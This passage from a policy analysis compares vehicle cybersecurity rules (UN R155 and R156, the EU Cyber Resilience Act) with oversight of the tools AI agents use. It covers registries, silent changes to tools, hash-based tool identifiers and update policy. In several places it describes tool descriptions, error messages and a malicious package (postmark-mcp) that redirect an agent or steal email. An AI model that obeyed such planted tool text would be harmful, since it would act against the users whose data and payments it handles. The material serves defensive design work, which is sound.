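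The CRA can also cover some functions of a company's servers but not others. A carmaker's phone app is a CRA product, so the server functions it calls directly, such as sending an unlock command, also come under the CRA. Functions that serve only the car do not. Medam infers this split from the guidance, which gives no example of a vehicle back-end. The Cariad service that exposed the locations of 800,000 cars would fall outside the CRA as a vehicle function, because it gathered charging data to improve batteries and no app depended on it to function.

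### Seventy-five products

Medam turned the boundary into four questions:

1. Is the product a vehicle, or designed exclusively to go into one? If so, does an R155 approval or a manufacturer's CSMS cover it?
2. Does another EU law fully cover its cybersecurity?
3. Is it a device, an app, a remote function that some product needs, or a standalone service?
4. Who puts it on the market, and does any carmaker's risk assessment include that company?

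A final check asks whether the product can read from a vehicle or act on it.

Medam then applied the questions to products from the target lists of the Pwn2Own Automotive hacking contest, security advisories about chargers, and public vulnerability records that mention vehicles. Medam set aside two products sold only outside the EU and classified 75.

| Class | Contents | Main reading | Second reading |
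|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Approved vehicles, and the parts and back-ends that a carmaker's CSMS covers | 11 | 11 |
| Periphery | Products that may fall under the CRA, such as chargers, trackers and apps | 47 | 25 |
| Boundary | Products that no single law clearly covers | 16 | 38 |
| Other | Standalone services and products that another EU law covers | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 16 Boundary products are in that category because public sources lack a necessary fact, such as whether an authority has approved a particular alarm. Another is a carmaker's online service whose functions come under different laws. The remaining three come under neither the CRA nor a compulsory R155 approval.

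Equipment made only for motorcycles can fall outside both the CRA and R155. In 2025 the Commission exempted motorcycles and this equipment from the CRA on the grounds that R155 would protect them equally well. But R155 becomes compulsory for new motorcycle types only in December 2027, and even then it will bind only the motorcycle's manufacturer. The maker of a tracker sold only for motorcycles therefore has no duties under either law, though the CRA would apply if the same tracker were also sold for cars.

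The second reading depends on UN R10, a regulation on electromagnetic interference that lets manufacturers of electronic devices apply to have them approved as components. If eligibility for this approval is enough to make a device a component, the CRA excludes it. R155 does not cover these devices either, because it applies to whole vehicles. This reading removes 22 dashcams, entertainment units, keyless-entry kits and trackers from the CRA's scope, and 25 of the 75 products fall outside both laws. Medam considers both readings open and reports both counts.

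Whichever reading is right, carmakers have little connection with many of these products. Of the 47 products in the Periphery, 26 are third-party products that can affect a vehicle but whose makers are not included in any carmaker's risk assessment. Under the second reading, CRA duties would also no longer apply to nine of those 26.

Medam wrote the procedure and applied it alone, so nobody knows whether a second lawyer or engineer would sort the products the same way. Medam also chose the search terms after a first look at the results. The sample contains many chargers and few dongles, and Medam could confirm EU sales for only five of the products. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the market. The jump from three products to 25 is more informative because it results from changing only one legal definition.

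### A tracker that could cut the fuel

The MV720, a GPS tracker from the Chinese company MiCODUS, lets owners track a vehicle and cut off its fuel if the vehicle is stolen. Owners send commands by text message or through an app. The tracker had users in 169 countries, according to iTnews' *GPS fleet tracker vulnerable, CISA warns*. Security Affairs' *Million of vehicles can be attacked via MiCODUS MV720 GPS Trackers* reports that MiCODUS has 420,000 customers, including military and police forces.

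In September 2021, researchers at the security company BitSight found that the server for MiCODUS GPS trackers accepted a master password built into the system. Anyone with the password could log in as a customer and send commands to the tracker as if they came from the owner. Those commands could reveal a vehicle's location and routes, cut its fuel or disarm its alarm, according to *MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker (Update A)* (2022) from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

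BitSight's researchers began trying to reach MiCODUS that month. CISA published a warning ten months later, on July 19, 2022. CISA (2022) announced six vulnerabilities, though Medam counts five in the advisory itself. MiCODUS had still supplied no fix the day before the warning, according to the public catalog entry for the master password, MITRE's *ICSA-22-200-01 MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker Use of Hard-coded Credentials* (2022). By September 20 the company had reportedly repaired its website and apps. The public record does not show that anyone used the flaws in an attack.

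Medam traced where such a warning would go under today's rules. A carmaker's security team might receive it in a general feed of advisories, but could act on it only if it knew that some of the company's cars carried the tracker. Medam assumes that carmakers keep no record of trackers that customers fit, so the warning would stop there.

If MiCODUS had sold units in the EU, it would now have to tell EU authorities about any actual attack or severe incident it learned of. It would not have to report a flaw that only researchers had found, and it would never have to tell a carmaker. The CRA will require manufacturers to publish a contact address for people who find flaws, but only for units sold from 11 December 2027 or substantially modified after that date.

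Suppose a carmaker noticed from its own data that someone was maliciously cutting off fuel to cars fitted with this tracker. The CRA would not require the carmaker to report this, because the tracker is not its product, and MiCODUS might not answer its messages. The carmaker could still report the attacks to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which accepts reports from anyone and can act as an intermediary.

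The warning might not reach the carmaker even if the device's maker behaved well. On February 20, 2017, the security company Argus told Bosch about two flaws in the Drivelog Connector, a diagnostic dongle, and its app. One let an attacker send messages on the car's internal network that could stop the engine. Bosch published an advisory less than eight weeks later, but Medam found no public sign that it also told the carmakers. Bosch's many contracts to supply parts to carmakers cover particular products, and Medam found none that covered the dongle.

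### A duty to look but no duty to tell

R155 requires a carmaker to monitor for vulnerabilities that affect its vehicle types, and it does not limit the sources the carmaker must watch. No provision that Medam reviewed requires the independent maker of a tracker or dongle to notify the carmaker.

The CRA requires a product's maker to report attacks to a CSIRT and the EU's cybersecurity agency, warn the product's users, and tell the developer of any flawed component. When a carmaker's customer buys a tracker, the carmaker is not among those the tracker's maker must notify. The EU also runs a public vulnerability database, but a flaw reported under the CRA appears there only after a fix exists, and only if the product's maker agrees.

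A carmaker can still learn a lot from public advisories if it watches the right ones. In July 2026, CERT@VDE, a German coordination center for industrial security, listed 20 vulnerabilities in a charging controller from Phoenix Contact. A carmaker that followed news about chargers could match the product to the charging system in its cars. It could not find out whether attackers were already using the flaws, because only Phoenix Contact would have that information. It could keep its cars from trusting the charger in the meantime but could not repair the charger.

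Information moved faster when one company controlled everything. Researchers told Škoda about flaws in its online car service on November 21, 2022, and Škoda fixed its servers in December. Cariad also closed its leak within about a month. Neither company needed another firm to pass on a warning, though two cases are too few to show a general difference in speed.

Medam suggests two inexpensive changes. Product makers could publish the warning they must already give their users in a machine-readable format, and state which vehicle connection the flaw affects. Carmakers could keep records for categories of add-on device, such as wireless diagnostic dongles, even if they do not know which customers own one. A search for new flaws in that category would then turn up an advisory like Bosch's.

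Lawmakers could go further and require device makers to notify carmakers directly, but a single channel that every carmaker reads would take less work and reach them all. A dongle that fits the standard diagnostic port works in cars from dozens of brands, so a small company notifying each carmaker itself might have to send dozens of notices about one flaw and could forget some.

### Approving add-on components separately

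Since March 2026, experts at the UN have been discussing whether authorities should approve the cybersecurity of add-on electronics. The United Kingdom submitted a proposal to a workshop that month. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would divide R155 into three parts, covering the approval of vehicles, components, and the installation of a component in a vehicle that already has R155 approval. Component makers would need their own CSMS, so R155 would bind them directly for the first time.

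GlobalAutoRegs reports that a paper of 26 June sorts components by how they connect to the vehicle. A component needs no new approval if it does not communicate with the vehicle, or if its only connection is mechanical or for power. If a component sends data to the vehicle or controls it, the component needs approval, and the vehicle's manufacturer and the installer must analyze the risk together.

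The same paper concludes that manufacturers would find it hard to assess the risk alone and would need contracts to share information about vulnerabilities. Answers to questions about the proposal also call for data-sharing agreements, and would have the component's maker tell the vehicle manufacturer when support ends (summary at GlobalAutoRegs). Contracts would therefore still be needed alongside separate approval. A large supplier of fleet trackers could probably reach agreements with the main carmakers, but they might not reply to a company that sells cheap dongles online.

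CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, wants the new system to exclude any part needed for a vehicle's first approval. It argues that security depends on how the parts interact, and that only the vehicle manufacturer can see the whole design, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Component/STU type approval under UN R155*. CLEPA's members would also avoid paying for a second approval. The argument is sound for a telematics unit the carmaker ordered, but it does not apply to a tracker the carmaker has never seen.

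The United Kingdom has narrowed its plan. After a meeting in London that ended on 1 July, it agreed to draft rules for components only and leave separate technical units for later. Its 28 August version covers only components that draw power or read data through interfaces already included in the vehicle's approval (GlobalAutoRegs). The MV720 would fall outside this first step because it can cut off fuel.

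Bosch's dongle is a harder case. Drivers plugged it in to read data from the car, but a flaw let attackers use it to send commands. An authority that sorted components by their advertised purpose would have wrongly grouped it with those that only read data. The limit would be reliable only if the car's gateway blocked every message from components that were only supposed to read.

No rule on component approval is in force. The working group was still discussing the plan after its meeting on 3 September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). On 20 November the Japanese testing laboratory NTSEL asked whether the component maker or the vehicle maker would need the certificate for installation (GlobalAutoRegs). The group plans to submit a working document in January 2027.

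Two related changes are further along. An April proposal would have spared manufacturers a further assessment of equipment that poses negligible cyber risk, or of ordinary household and office equipment that takes only power from the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs). In September, UNECE's working party adopted a clarification of R155's scope and an amended version of Germany's proposal that one authority issue both a company's certificate and its vehicle approvals. Countries are due to vote on both in March 2027.

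### When an agent's tool falls under the CRA

Whether the CRA covers an agent's tool depends largely on where the tool runs. Software that a user downloads and runs is a product under the Commission's guidance, while software that the user only accesses remotely is usually a service (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). Browser extensions count as products, but ordinary websites do not, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

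A company's remote software can still come under the CRA as part of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without the software, and if the product's manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. The answers below are inferences from these tests and, except in the last row, assume that a company supplies the software commercially in the EU.

| Software | Does the CRA probably apply? |
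|---|---|
| A host application that the user installs | Yes |
| An agent that the user can reach only through a website | No |
| A tool server that the user installs | Yes |
| Another company's remote tool server | No |
| A remote server that the host's developer built and the installed host needs | Yes, as part of the host |
| A free tool server that a volunteer publishes in a public code repository | No |

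A developer could therefore take a tool out of the CRA's scope by moving it from users' computers to the developer's own server. The move would not make the tool safer, and users would find it harder to inspect. The developer could also change the tool without users installing an update. Other laws might still apply, such as the EU's rules for cloud providers.

The CRA treats open-source authors more leniently. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, sharing code in a public repository does not generally count as placing a product on the market. Contributors also do not become responsible for a project if others control its releases. Authors can accept donations, even when these exceed their costs, and can sell consulting separately.

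An author who charges for the software itself becomes a manufacturer. An author who gives it away can also become one if the software earns money through other products or services, or if users must hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. According to Orrick, a company that offers free and paid versions of the same open-source program has fewer duties for the free version, as an open-source "steward", and an individual who does the same has no duties for it.

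An email company that gives away a connector to its paid service might therefore count as the connector's manufacturer, but a stranger who copies the connector and publishes it for free probably would not. The rule spares volunteers paperwork they could not handle, but it also leaves packages like postmark-mcp to criminal law and the registry's operator.

The developer of a host has more duties for tools it builds in than for tools users add. If it integrates a free component into its product, it must check that component with due care, although it does not become responsible for the component's own compliance. When a user adds a tool later, the developer has not integrated it, but the developer's risk assessment must still cover reasonably foreseeable use, as Addleshaw Goddard points out. A developer that invites users to connect any tool can foresee that some tools will be hostile.

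The Commission approved the guidance on 27 July 2026. Orrick describes it as adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu reports that formal adoption must wait until all language versions are ready. The CRA's main requirements apply from December 2027 either way.

### A list of connected tools

A host application has an advantage over a carmaker, which cannot easily find out what its customers have plugged into their cars. The host requests a list of tools from every server, so it already has the information that was missing in the MiCODUS case and only needs to keep it. The saved lists would also supply part of the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend.

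A useful record would identify the publisher, the version or web address, the tool descriptions the model received, and the permissions of any token the server holds. The host could compare these records daily with public lists of malicious packages and disconnect any server that matches.

A host with an inventory could have switched off the copies of postmark-mcp that stayed on users' computers after the developer deleted it from npm. But the public malware record appeared nine days after the malicious version was released. By then the developer would have taken between 27,000 and 135,000 emails at Koi's estimated rate, which may be an overestimate.

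An inventory of someone's tools can itself expose private information, such as which bank they use or whether they use a service for managing an illness. The host can avoid sending the inventory to its developer by downloading the names of dangerous tools and checking for matches on the user's computer, as antivirus programs have long done.

The record will also have gaps. It can include a remote server but not the libraries or other companies' services behind it. A business whose staff use several host applications would need to combine the lists from each one, and a tool that an employee connected through a personal account would not appear in any of them.

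### Checking who published a tool

Medam's records at least name a maker for each of the 26 third-party products, but registries often cannot do so for tool servers. A user who sees a familiar company's name cannot easily tell whether that company published the package.

A registry can require anyone who uses a company's name to prove that they control the company's web domain. This check would have stopped postmark-mcp from appearing under Postmark's name. The registry would have to repeat the check, because a publisher's account can change hands. A check made only at listing would have missed the abandoned account names that Li and Gao found.

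Volunteers may have good reasons to stay anonymous. They could sign each version with the same digital key, which would prove that one publisher made them all without revealing who it was. The signature would protect users if a stranger took over the name, but not if the publisher turned dishonest. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, could have signed both the harmless versions and the malicious one.

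Identity checks are therefore most useful after a tool turns out to be harmful. A registry that knows who published it can remove that publisher's other tools, and a customer can sue. Neither helps much if the publisher is a shell company in another country. Like the marketplace badges that TrendAI examined, an identity check is not evidence that the code is safe.

### Telling the host applications

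The duty missing from the vehicle rules would be easier to create for agents. A registry could require listed publishers to report serious flaws to the makers of host applications they know their tool works with. Publishers often advertise these applications by name, and a few large ones would probably account for most of a tool's users, so notifying their makers could protect more people than sending thousands of emails to individual users.

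Authors of packages that run on users' computers may not know which hosts people use, but they could send a single notice to the registry, which would pass it on. The notice should list the affected versions and tools in a standard format, so that each host could check it against its inventory automatically. This adapts Medam's suggestion for device makers.

If a publisher told fifty hosts about a flaw before repairing it, one of them might leak the details to attackers. A similar risk arises when manufacturers report flaws to the developers of components. Under the Commission's guidance, manufacturers should follow the developer's own disclosure process where one exists, especially if news of an unrepaired flaw would increase the danger. If a flaw is not yet public, a tool's publisher could tell hosts only which versions to disconnect, and explain why after the repair.

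Hosts also need a way to send reports to publishers. Wen's team could not find a contact for many dongle makers, and BitSight had the same trouble with MiCODUS. A registry could send each publisher a test message twice a year and suspend the listings of those who don't reply. This would remove some harmless tools with absent authors, but it would also remove tools that nobody would repair.

Only honest publishers would comply with these duties. A publisher that steals will not report the theft, so hosts would still need outside researchers and a way to act on their findings.

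### Requirements that rise with a tool's power

Applying all these checks to every tool would be wasteful, since a currency converter can do far less harm than a payment tool. The UN paper of June 2026 offers a model, because it sets requirements according to how a component connects to the vehicle. Adapted to agents, it might look like this:

| Tier | Component in a vehicle | Tool for an agent | Before the host connects it |
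|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Draws only power | Receives no private data and returns only a number or a fixed choice | The host adds it to the inventory |
| Middle | Sends data to the vehicle | Reads private data or returns free text | The registry confirms the publisher, who agrees to report flaws |
| High | Controls the vehicle | Sends data out or takes actions that are hard to undo | An independent reviewer examines the tool, and the host's developer assesses the connection |

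Few tools would qualify for the low tier today, because even the description of a tool that adds numbers can redirect an email, as Li and Gao's test showed. The host would have to write the descriptions of low-tier tools itself and reject any answer in the wrong format. Error messages would have to be codes from a fixed list, because false error messages misled models even more often than false descriptions did.

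The UN paper requires the same approval for components that send data and components that control the vehicle. There is a good case for keeping the requirements for the middle and high tiers similar for agents too, because free text from a search tool can lead a model to misuse a payment tool. The separate review for the high tier is justified mainly because tools in that tier can do permanent damage.

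The British plan would begin with the least dangerous components, which makes sense for a regulator that is still testing its procedure. Hosts would gain more by starting with the most dangerous tools, such as those that make payments or delete records. They probably have far fewer of these than tools for looking things up, and mistakes with them do the most harm.

Bosch's dongle illustrates why a tool's tier should depend on what the host allows it to do. If a tool is only supposed to read a calendar, its token should not permit changes, and the calendar service should refuse them. A tool that requests broader permissions would move up a tier, however it is labeled. The host would also have to check each new tool together with those already connected, since Zha and colleagues found tools that were dangerous only in combination.

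## Software updates and tools that change after approval

A tool can change after its review, which then describes an old version. Vehicle regulators face the same problem. An authority may approve the steering of a car model, and two years later the manufacturer may send new steering software to every car over the mobile network, while the approval documents still describe the old software.

Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, described the aim of UN R156 as ensuring that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval. Manufacturers wanted to update cars for as long as people drove them and to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already registered.

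### How R156 handles an update

A manufacturer must first get a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. In the original text of R156, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, this certificate is valid for at most three years, like the cybersecurity certificate. Its expiry does not put existing vehicle approvals at risk, whereas expiry of the cybersecurity certificate can do so under R155.

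The manufacturer must also know exactly which software each approved system contains. It can identify this software with an RX software identification number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of a vehicle regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so the steering software has an R79SWIN. For each RXSWIN, a register lists all the relevant software, the versions before and after every update, and data for detecting alterations, such as a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered.

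An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must be able to show the authorities the matching entry in the register. A manufacturer that doesn't store the numbers in the car must declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through the port. In both cases, the manufacturer must protect the numbers or versions from unauthorized changes.

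Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to work out:

- which vehicles should get it, and whether it suits their last known hardware and software
- which other systems depend on the one it changes
- whether it affects an approved system or any value used to approve that system
- whether it adds, changes or switches on a function that was absent or inactive at approval
- whether it affects anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation

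The answers to the third and fourth questions determine what happens to the approval. A new icon on the entertainment screen probably affects nothing that an authority approved, so the manufacturer records its assessment and releases the update. New steering software may require an extension of the steering approval or a new approval. If it does, the manufacturer must also change the R79SWIN.

Under R156, the manufacturer must notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle type's approval under that regulation. The authority can accept that the vehicle type still complies or demand a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval and informs the other countries that apply the regulation.

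The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering and keep invalid ones out of the car. The Jeep's chip that accepted unsigned software would have failed this requirement.

R156 adds rules for wireless updates because no mechanic is there if one fails. The car must have enough power to finish the update and to recover from a failure. It must be able to restore the previous version after a failed or interrupted update, or enter a safe state in which it operates without unreasonable risk. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation.

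R156 also requires the manufacturer to be able to tell the user before an update what it is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable, and to report afterward whether it worked. It does not require the user's consent, and the driver has no part in deciding whether the approval still holds.

### The 2026 amendments

In the original text, manufacturers could choose whether to use RXSWINs. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the 01 series of amendments in November 2025 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. The amendments probably took effect on 4 June 2026, the date GlobalAutoRegs gives for another regulation's amendment from the same session.

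The 01 series makes RXSWINs part of the rules for updating registered cars. According to a paper on interpreting the series, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during these updates, except for systems it does not plan to update. An early draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), would have let countries phase out first registrations of vehicles without RXSWINs by 2028.

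R156 became compulsory for more vehicles in 2026. Great Britain began requiring it for new types of complete and base vehicles on 1 June, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) had announced. The agency gives 7 July as the EU date for all new complete vehicles whose manufacturers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration.

### What authorities still find difficult

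Vehicle approval law focuses on the moment of sale, but R156 also requires manufacturers to show compliance later. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarizes a November 2025 action plan that called for a way to number the extensions that updates create and a study of how updates affect existing approvals. Without such numbering, two cars of the same approved type could run different software with the same approval number. The numbering was still undecided in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Cyber Security task force (aka CS/OTA) status report to GRVA*.

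Stricter rules can also make older cars harder to update. If an authority approved a car's steering in 2024 and the steering rules became stricter in 2027, a repair to the 2024 software might need approval under rules that the old hardware cannot meet. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a May 2026 proposal would let manufacturers apply for separate software approvals for registered cars and new ones. The proposal would also stop authorities from treating production as permanently ended while a manufacturer is still seeking extensions for updates.

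The numbers also have to appear in the separate regulations on brakes, steering and other systems. OICA, the carmakers' association, doubted in February that adding them to every regulation was worthwhile and warned of circular references to R156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September the responsible working party put off a decision on the amendments until its next session. By then the experts had decided to leave R155 out, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, so a car's cybersecurity approval may not get its own number.

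### Tools that change without an installation

A car's software changes only when someone installs an update, but the operator of a remote tool server can change a tool without the user doing anything. Two studies from 2026 measured how often the public listings of MCP servers change.

Kraishan compared successive versions of servers in the official registry, using records from September 2025 to August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan called a change "silent" if the server kept the same identifiers but its description changed or its address led somewhere else.

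In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry, covering 19,099 servers over the 89 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Bharti hashed each server's whole entry and its description separately, then looked for hashes that changed.

| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with any measured change | 51.1% of those with several versions | 11.9% within 30 days |
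| Servers with a changed description | 36.4% of those with several versions | 3.3% within 30 days |
| Servers with a silent change | 40.6% of those with several versions | Not measured |
| Servers moved to a different host address | 4.2% of those with several versions | Not measured |

Kraishan's percentages look alarming partly because they exclude servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21 percent of the whole registry. Bharti found a similar share, with about a quarter of the servers observed at least ten times changing during the 89 days, although the two studies counted different things.

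"Silent" changes also include many harmless edits, such as spelling corrections. Among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication, so many developers were probably fixing a new listing. Bharti found a similar pattern in a group of servers followed from their arrival, which had 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week and 6.9 by their tenth week.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host address matter more. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A user's agent would keep sending data under the same server name, but to a computer the user had never approved.

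Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. This does not show that the changes caused the weaknesses, and Kraishan thinks careless development probably causes both. If so, a registry that cannot inspect all the code could use frequent changes as an easy-to-check warning sign.

Bharti used the snapshots to test a policy of rechecking the servers that have changed most often. Rechecking the top 5 percent caught only about a fifth of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had changed their description before, and roughly half of the servers with later changes had not yet appeared when Bharti made the ranking. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and checking the full registry at regular intervals.

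Bharti has a commercial interest in the answer, because Bharti's paid scanner, mcpindex.ai, screens these same descriptions and would benefit if hosts decided to repeat old checks. But others can verify the main rates from the published data, and one of the main results is that listings age about three times more slowly over 30 days than a simple projection from the daily rate suggests.

Bharti also reported that 747 of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts applied to descriptions that were no longer published. In about half of those cases, the scanner had used an outdated copy of the registry, so the verdict was already out of date when it was issued. Outsiders cannot check these figures because Bharti has not released the scanner's records.

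Neither study measured changes in the tools themselves. The registry holds a description of each server, at most 100 characters long, but not the tool descriptions that the model reads. All of a server's tool descriptions could change, and both studies would still count the server as unchanged.

### An identifier for an agent's tools

A host can see the tool descriptions, so it could build something like an RXSWIN itself. The illustrative design below uses the office manager's agent, which has a mail tool and a payment tool.

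The host takes four pieces of information about each tool: its name, its description, the schema of its inputs and its permissions. The server supplies the first three. The host has to add the permissions from its own settings and the access token. It hashes each piece, joins the four results and hashes them again:

tool code = H(H(name) + H(description) + H(schema) + H(permissions))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the plus signs mean joining the codes end to end. The host then sorts the tool codes, joins them and hashes the result to get one identifier for the whole set. Sorting keeps the identifier the same even if the servers list their tools in a different order.

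The host must also write each piece in exactly the same form every time. When Bharti first compared hashes, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false alarms, because only one of the two programs had removed surrounding spaces before hashing.

Suppose the manager approves the two tools, and the payment tool then changes in one of three ways. Its developer might add a sentence to the description telling the model to take the account number from the latest email. The payment limit might rise from $500 to $50,000. Or the developer might change the server's code to send a copy of every payment order to a stranger, while leaving the description unchanged. The codes in the table are invented and shortened to three characters.

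| Part of the payment tool | As approved | New wording | Wider permission | Altered server code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 3f1 | 3f1 | 3f1 | 3f1 |
| Description | 8c0 | d27 | 8c0 | 8c0 |
| Input schema | 51e | 51e | 51e | 51e |
| Permissions | a94 | a94 | 0b6 | a94 |
| Identifier for the tool set | 7d2 | e15 | 46c | 7d2 |

The new wording changes the identifier, and the separate codes show the host which part to examine. Correcting a comma would also change the identifier, so a new identifier is a reason to investigate but is not evidence of an attack.

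The identifier reflects the wider permission only if the host has been told about it. If the payment company enforces the limit on its own server and raises it without telling the host, neither the recorded permissions nor the identifier changes.

It misses the altered code, which is how postmark-mcp stole emails. For a package that runs on the user's computer, the host could detect the change by adding a hash of the package's files as a fifth piece. The hash would have to include the libraries that the package downloads, because a developer can leave their versions unspecified. The host can't hash a remote server's code because it has no access to it.

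The four pieces also leave out the server's address, so a host that used only them would miss the kind of address change that Kraishan found in 370 servers. Adding the address would let the host detect these changes with almost no extra effort.

Unlike this identifier, an RXSWIN is a number that the manufacturer assigns and changes only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. The hashes stay in a register linked to that number. A host could likewise keep every hash and give the tool set a new number only for changes that matter, but someone would have to decide which changes those are. R156 gives that job to a manufacturer whose processes an authority has certified, and no one holds such a certificate for agent tools.

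### Urgent fixes and hostile updates

If someone had to reapprove every change, users would stay exposed to known flaws while they waited. Reapproval would also require many assessors. Bharti counted about 39 changed descriptions a day in the last 30 days of the study. If each took an assessor one working day to recheck, the work would occupy about 60 people full time, not counting any review of code.

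Accepting every change automatically is quick, but it allows an update to make a tool that users already trust malicious. Accepting only updates that leave the identifier unchanged does not prevent this. A developer who fixes a security flaw often changes only the code, and so does a developer who adds a line that steals emails, so the two updates look the same to the host.

R156 avoids most of the delay by making the manufacturer sort its own updates. Those that don't affect an approved function can go out at once, and the authority can inspect the records later. The rest may have to wait, even if they fix a security flaw, because R156 has no emergency procedure to exempt them. The sorting works because the manufacturer has the code, tests it before release and could lose its certificate for sorting dishonestly.

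Agent developers could reproduce parts of the vehicle update rules with three existing techniques. With version pinning, the host records the exact version of a tool that the user approved and refuses any other. Signing lets the host check who issued an update and whether anyone altered it on the way. Renewed consent means asking the user to approve the tool again after it changes.

| What R156 requires | Closest technique for agents | What is still missing |
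|---|---|---|
| A register of versions with data for detecting alterations | Pinning to a version and its hash | The host cannot pin the code on a remote server |
| Protection of updates from tampering | Signing | A dishonest developer's signature is also valid |
| An assessment of each update's effect on approved functions | Comparing tool-set identifiers | Nobody accountable has assessed the code |
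| Notice to an authority, and an extension if necessary | Renewed consent | The user cannot test the tool |
| A return to the previous version or a safe state | Reinstalling the old package or disconnecting the tool | A remote operator may have deleted the old version |

Pinning is most useful against a package that becomes malicious in a later version. A user who had pinned any of the harmless early versions of postmark-mcp would not have received the malicious one. Kraishan recommends that hosts record a server's address and package hash when they first connect and tell the user if either changes. But a pinned package also keeps its old flaws until someone changes the pinned version.

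Renewed consent is the weakest substitute because it gives users an authority's job without any way of doing it. Asking them about every change would also soon produce approval fatigue. If servers changed independently and at Bharti's average rates, a user with 20 of them would have a 92 percent chance of at least one changed registry entry in a month, but only a 49 percent chance of at least one changed description. Kraishan would require new consent when a server moves to a different host address, which happens rarely enough for users to take the request seriously.

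A waiting period would help with packages. A host that held ordinary updates for ten days would have avoided the hostile version of postmark-mcp, which was in the public malware record before the ten days were up. This depends on security companies examining new versions during the wait, since they would have fewer early users to learn from. Urgent fixes would need an exception, but an attacker could label a hostile update "urgent". Rather than trust the label, the host could skip the wait only when a public vulnerability record lists the version the user already has.

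If the old version has a known flaw and nobody has examined the new one, the host could apply R156's idea of a safe state and disconnect the payment tool. The manager would have to pay invoices by hand for a few days, a small inconvenience compared with a stolen payment. The disruption would be much greater for a company whose agent handles thousands of orders a day, so such a company would do better to keep a second tool ready.

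None of this lets users of a remote server keep the old version, because the operator has usually replaced it already. The operator could keep earlier versions running at separate addresses for a fixed period and sign a statement of what each contains. The host would still have to trust the operator about what code is running.

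## Monitoring, incident reporting and the end of support

Under R155, a carmaker must watch for attacks on a vehicle type as long as anyone still drives one. Nobody has a comparable duty for an AI agent's tools, and the author of a free tool server can stop maintaining it without telling anyone.

### Watching cars on the road

UNECE's regulation R155 requires manufacturers to monitor continually and to include cars after their first registration. Manufacturers must be able to detect attacks from the cars' own data and logs, and the cars must provide data that lets investigators analyze an attack afterward. Manufacturers must deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define.

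The manufacturer must report its monitoring findings to the authority at least once a year, or more often "if relevant", and confirm that its protections still work. A company that reports every December could therefore wait 11 months to report an attack in January, if it did not consider an earlier report relevant. The authority checks the report and can order the manufacturer to repair a protection that has stopped working. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the company's CSMS certificate. Losing the certificate is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep selling cars, but matters much less to one that has left the market.

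If a carmaker builds a model for eight years and the last car stays on the road for another 20, its duty to monitor the model lasts 28 years, compared with the two years that the Model Context Protocol has existed.

Large carmakers often give this work to a vehicle security operations center (VSOC), a team that collects alerts from cars and servers. According to Medam, ISO/SAE 21434 divides the work into monitoring, evaluating events, analyzing vulnerabilities and managing them. In a case like Kia's, analysts might notice a new dealer account replacing the email addresses of owners it had never dealt with. They would decide whether this was a mistake or an attack, find the missing check in the dealer portal, then close the portal and follow the repair until it was finished. Alerts from the cars would not have helped much, because each car received a genuine command.

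Carmakers also share information about threats and flaws through the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), which they set up in the United States in 2015. Sharing is most useful when several brands depend on the same supplier, as Honda and Nissan did on Sirius XM. Membership is voluntary, and the small companies that sell cheap dongles have little reason to join.

### Nine months to repair a Jeep

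In October 2014, Miller and Valasek first told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in the Jeep's entertainment system. The company released a software update about nine months later, on July 16, 2015. *Wired* published its account of the highway demonstration on July 21, and the recall followed three days later.

The company was not responsible for all of the delay, because the researchers discovered how far the attack could reach only during those months. But the update was already available as an optional download when the article appeared, and it became a recall only because of the publicity.

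Unlike an ordinary update, a recall comes with notification deadlines and a public record. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA, and then generally 60 days to notify owners. Anyone can look up whether a car is affected. A recall can still fail because the owner may throw the letter away. A remote update avoids this problem, and NHTSA still treats it as a recall if it corrects a safety defect, so the public record remains.

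Smaller products can take longer to repair. The reported repair of the MiCODUS tracker came about a year after researchers first tried to contact its maker. The public record shows no malicious attack in either case, so neither would have triggered a reporting deadline under the EU's new rules.

### Twenty-four hours to report an attack

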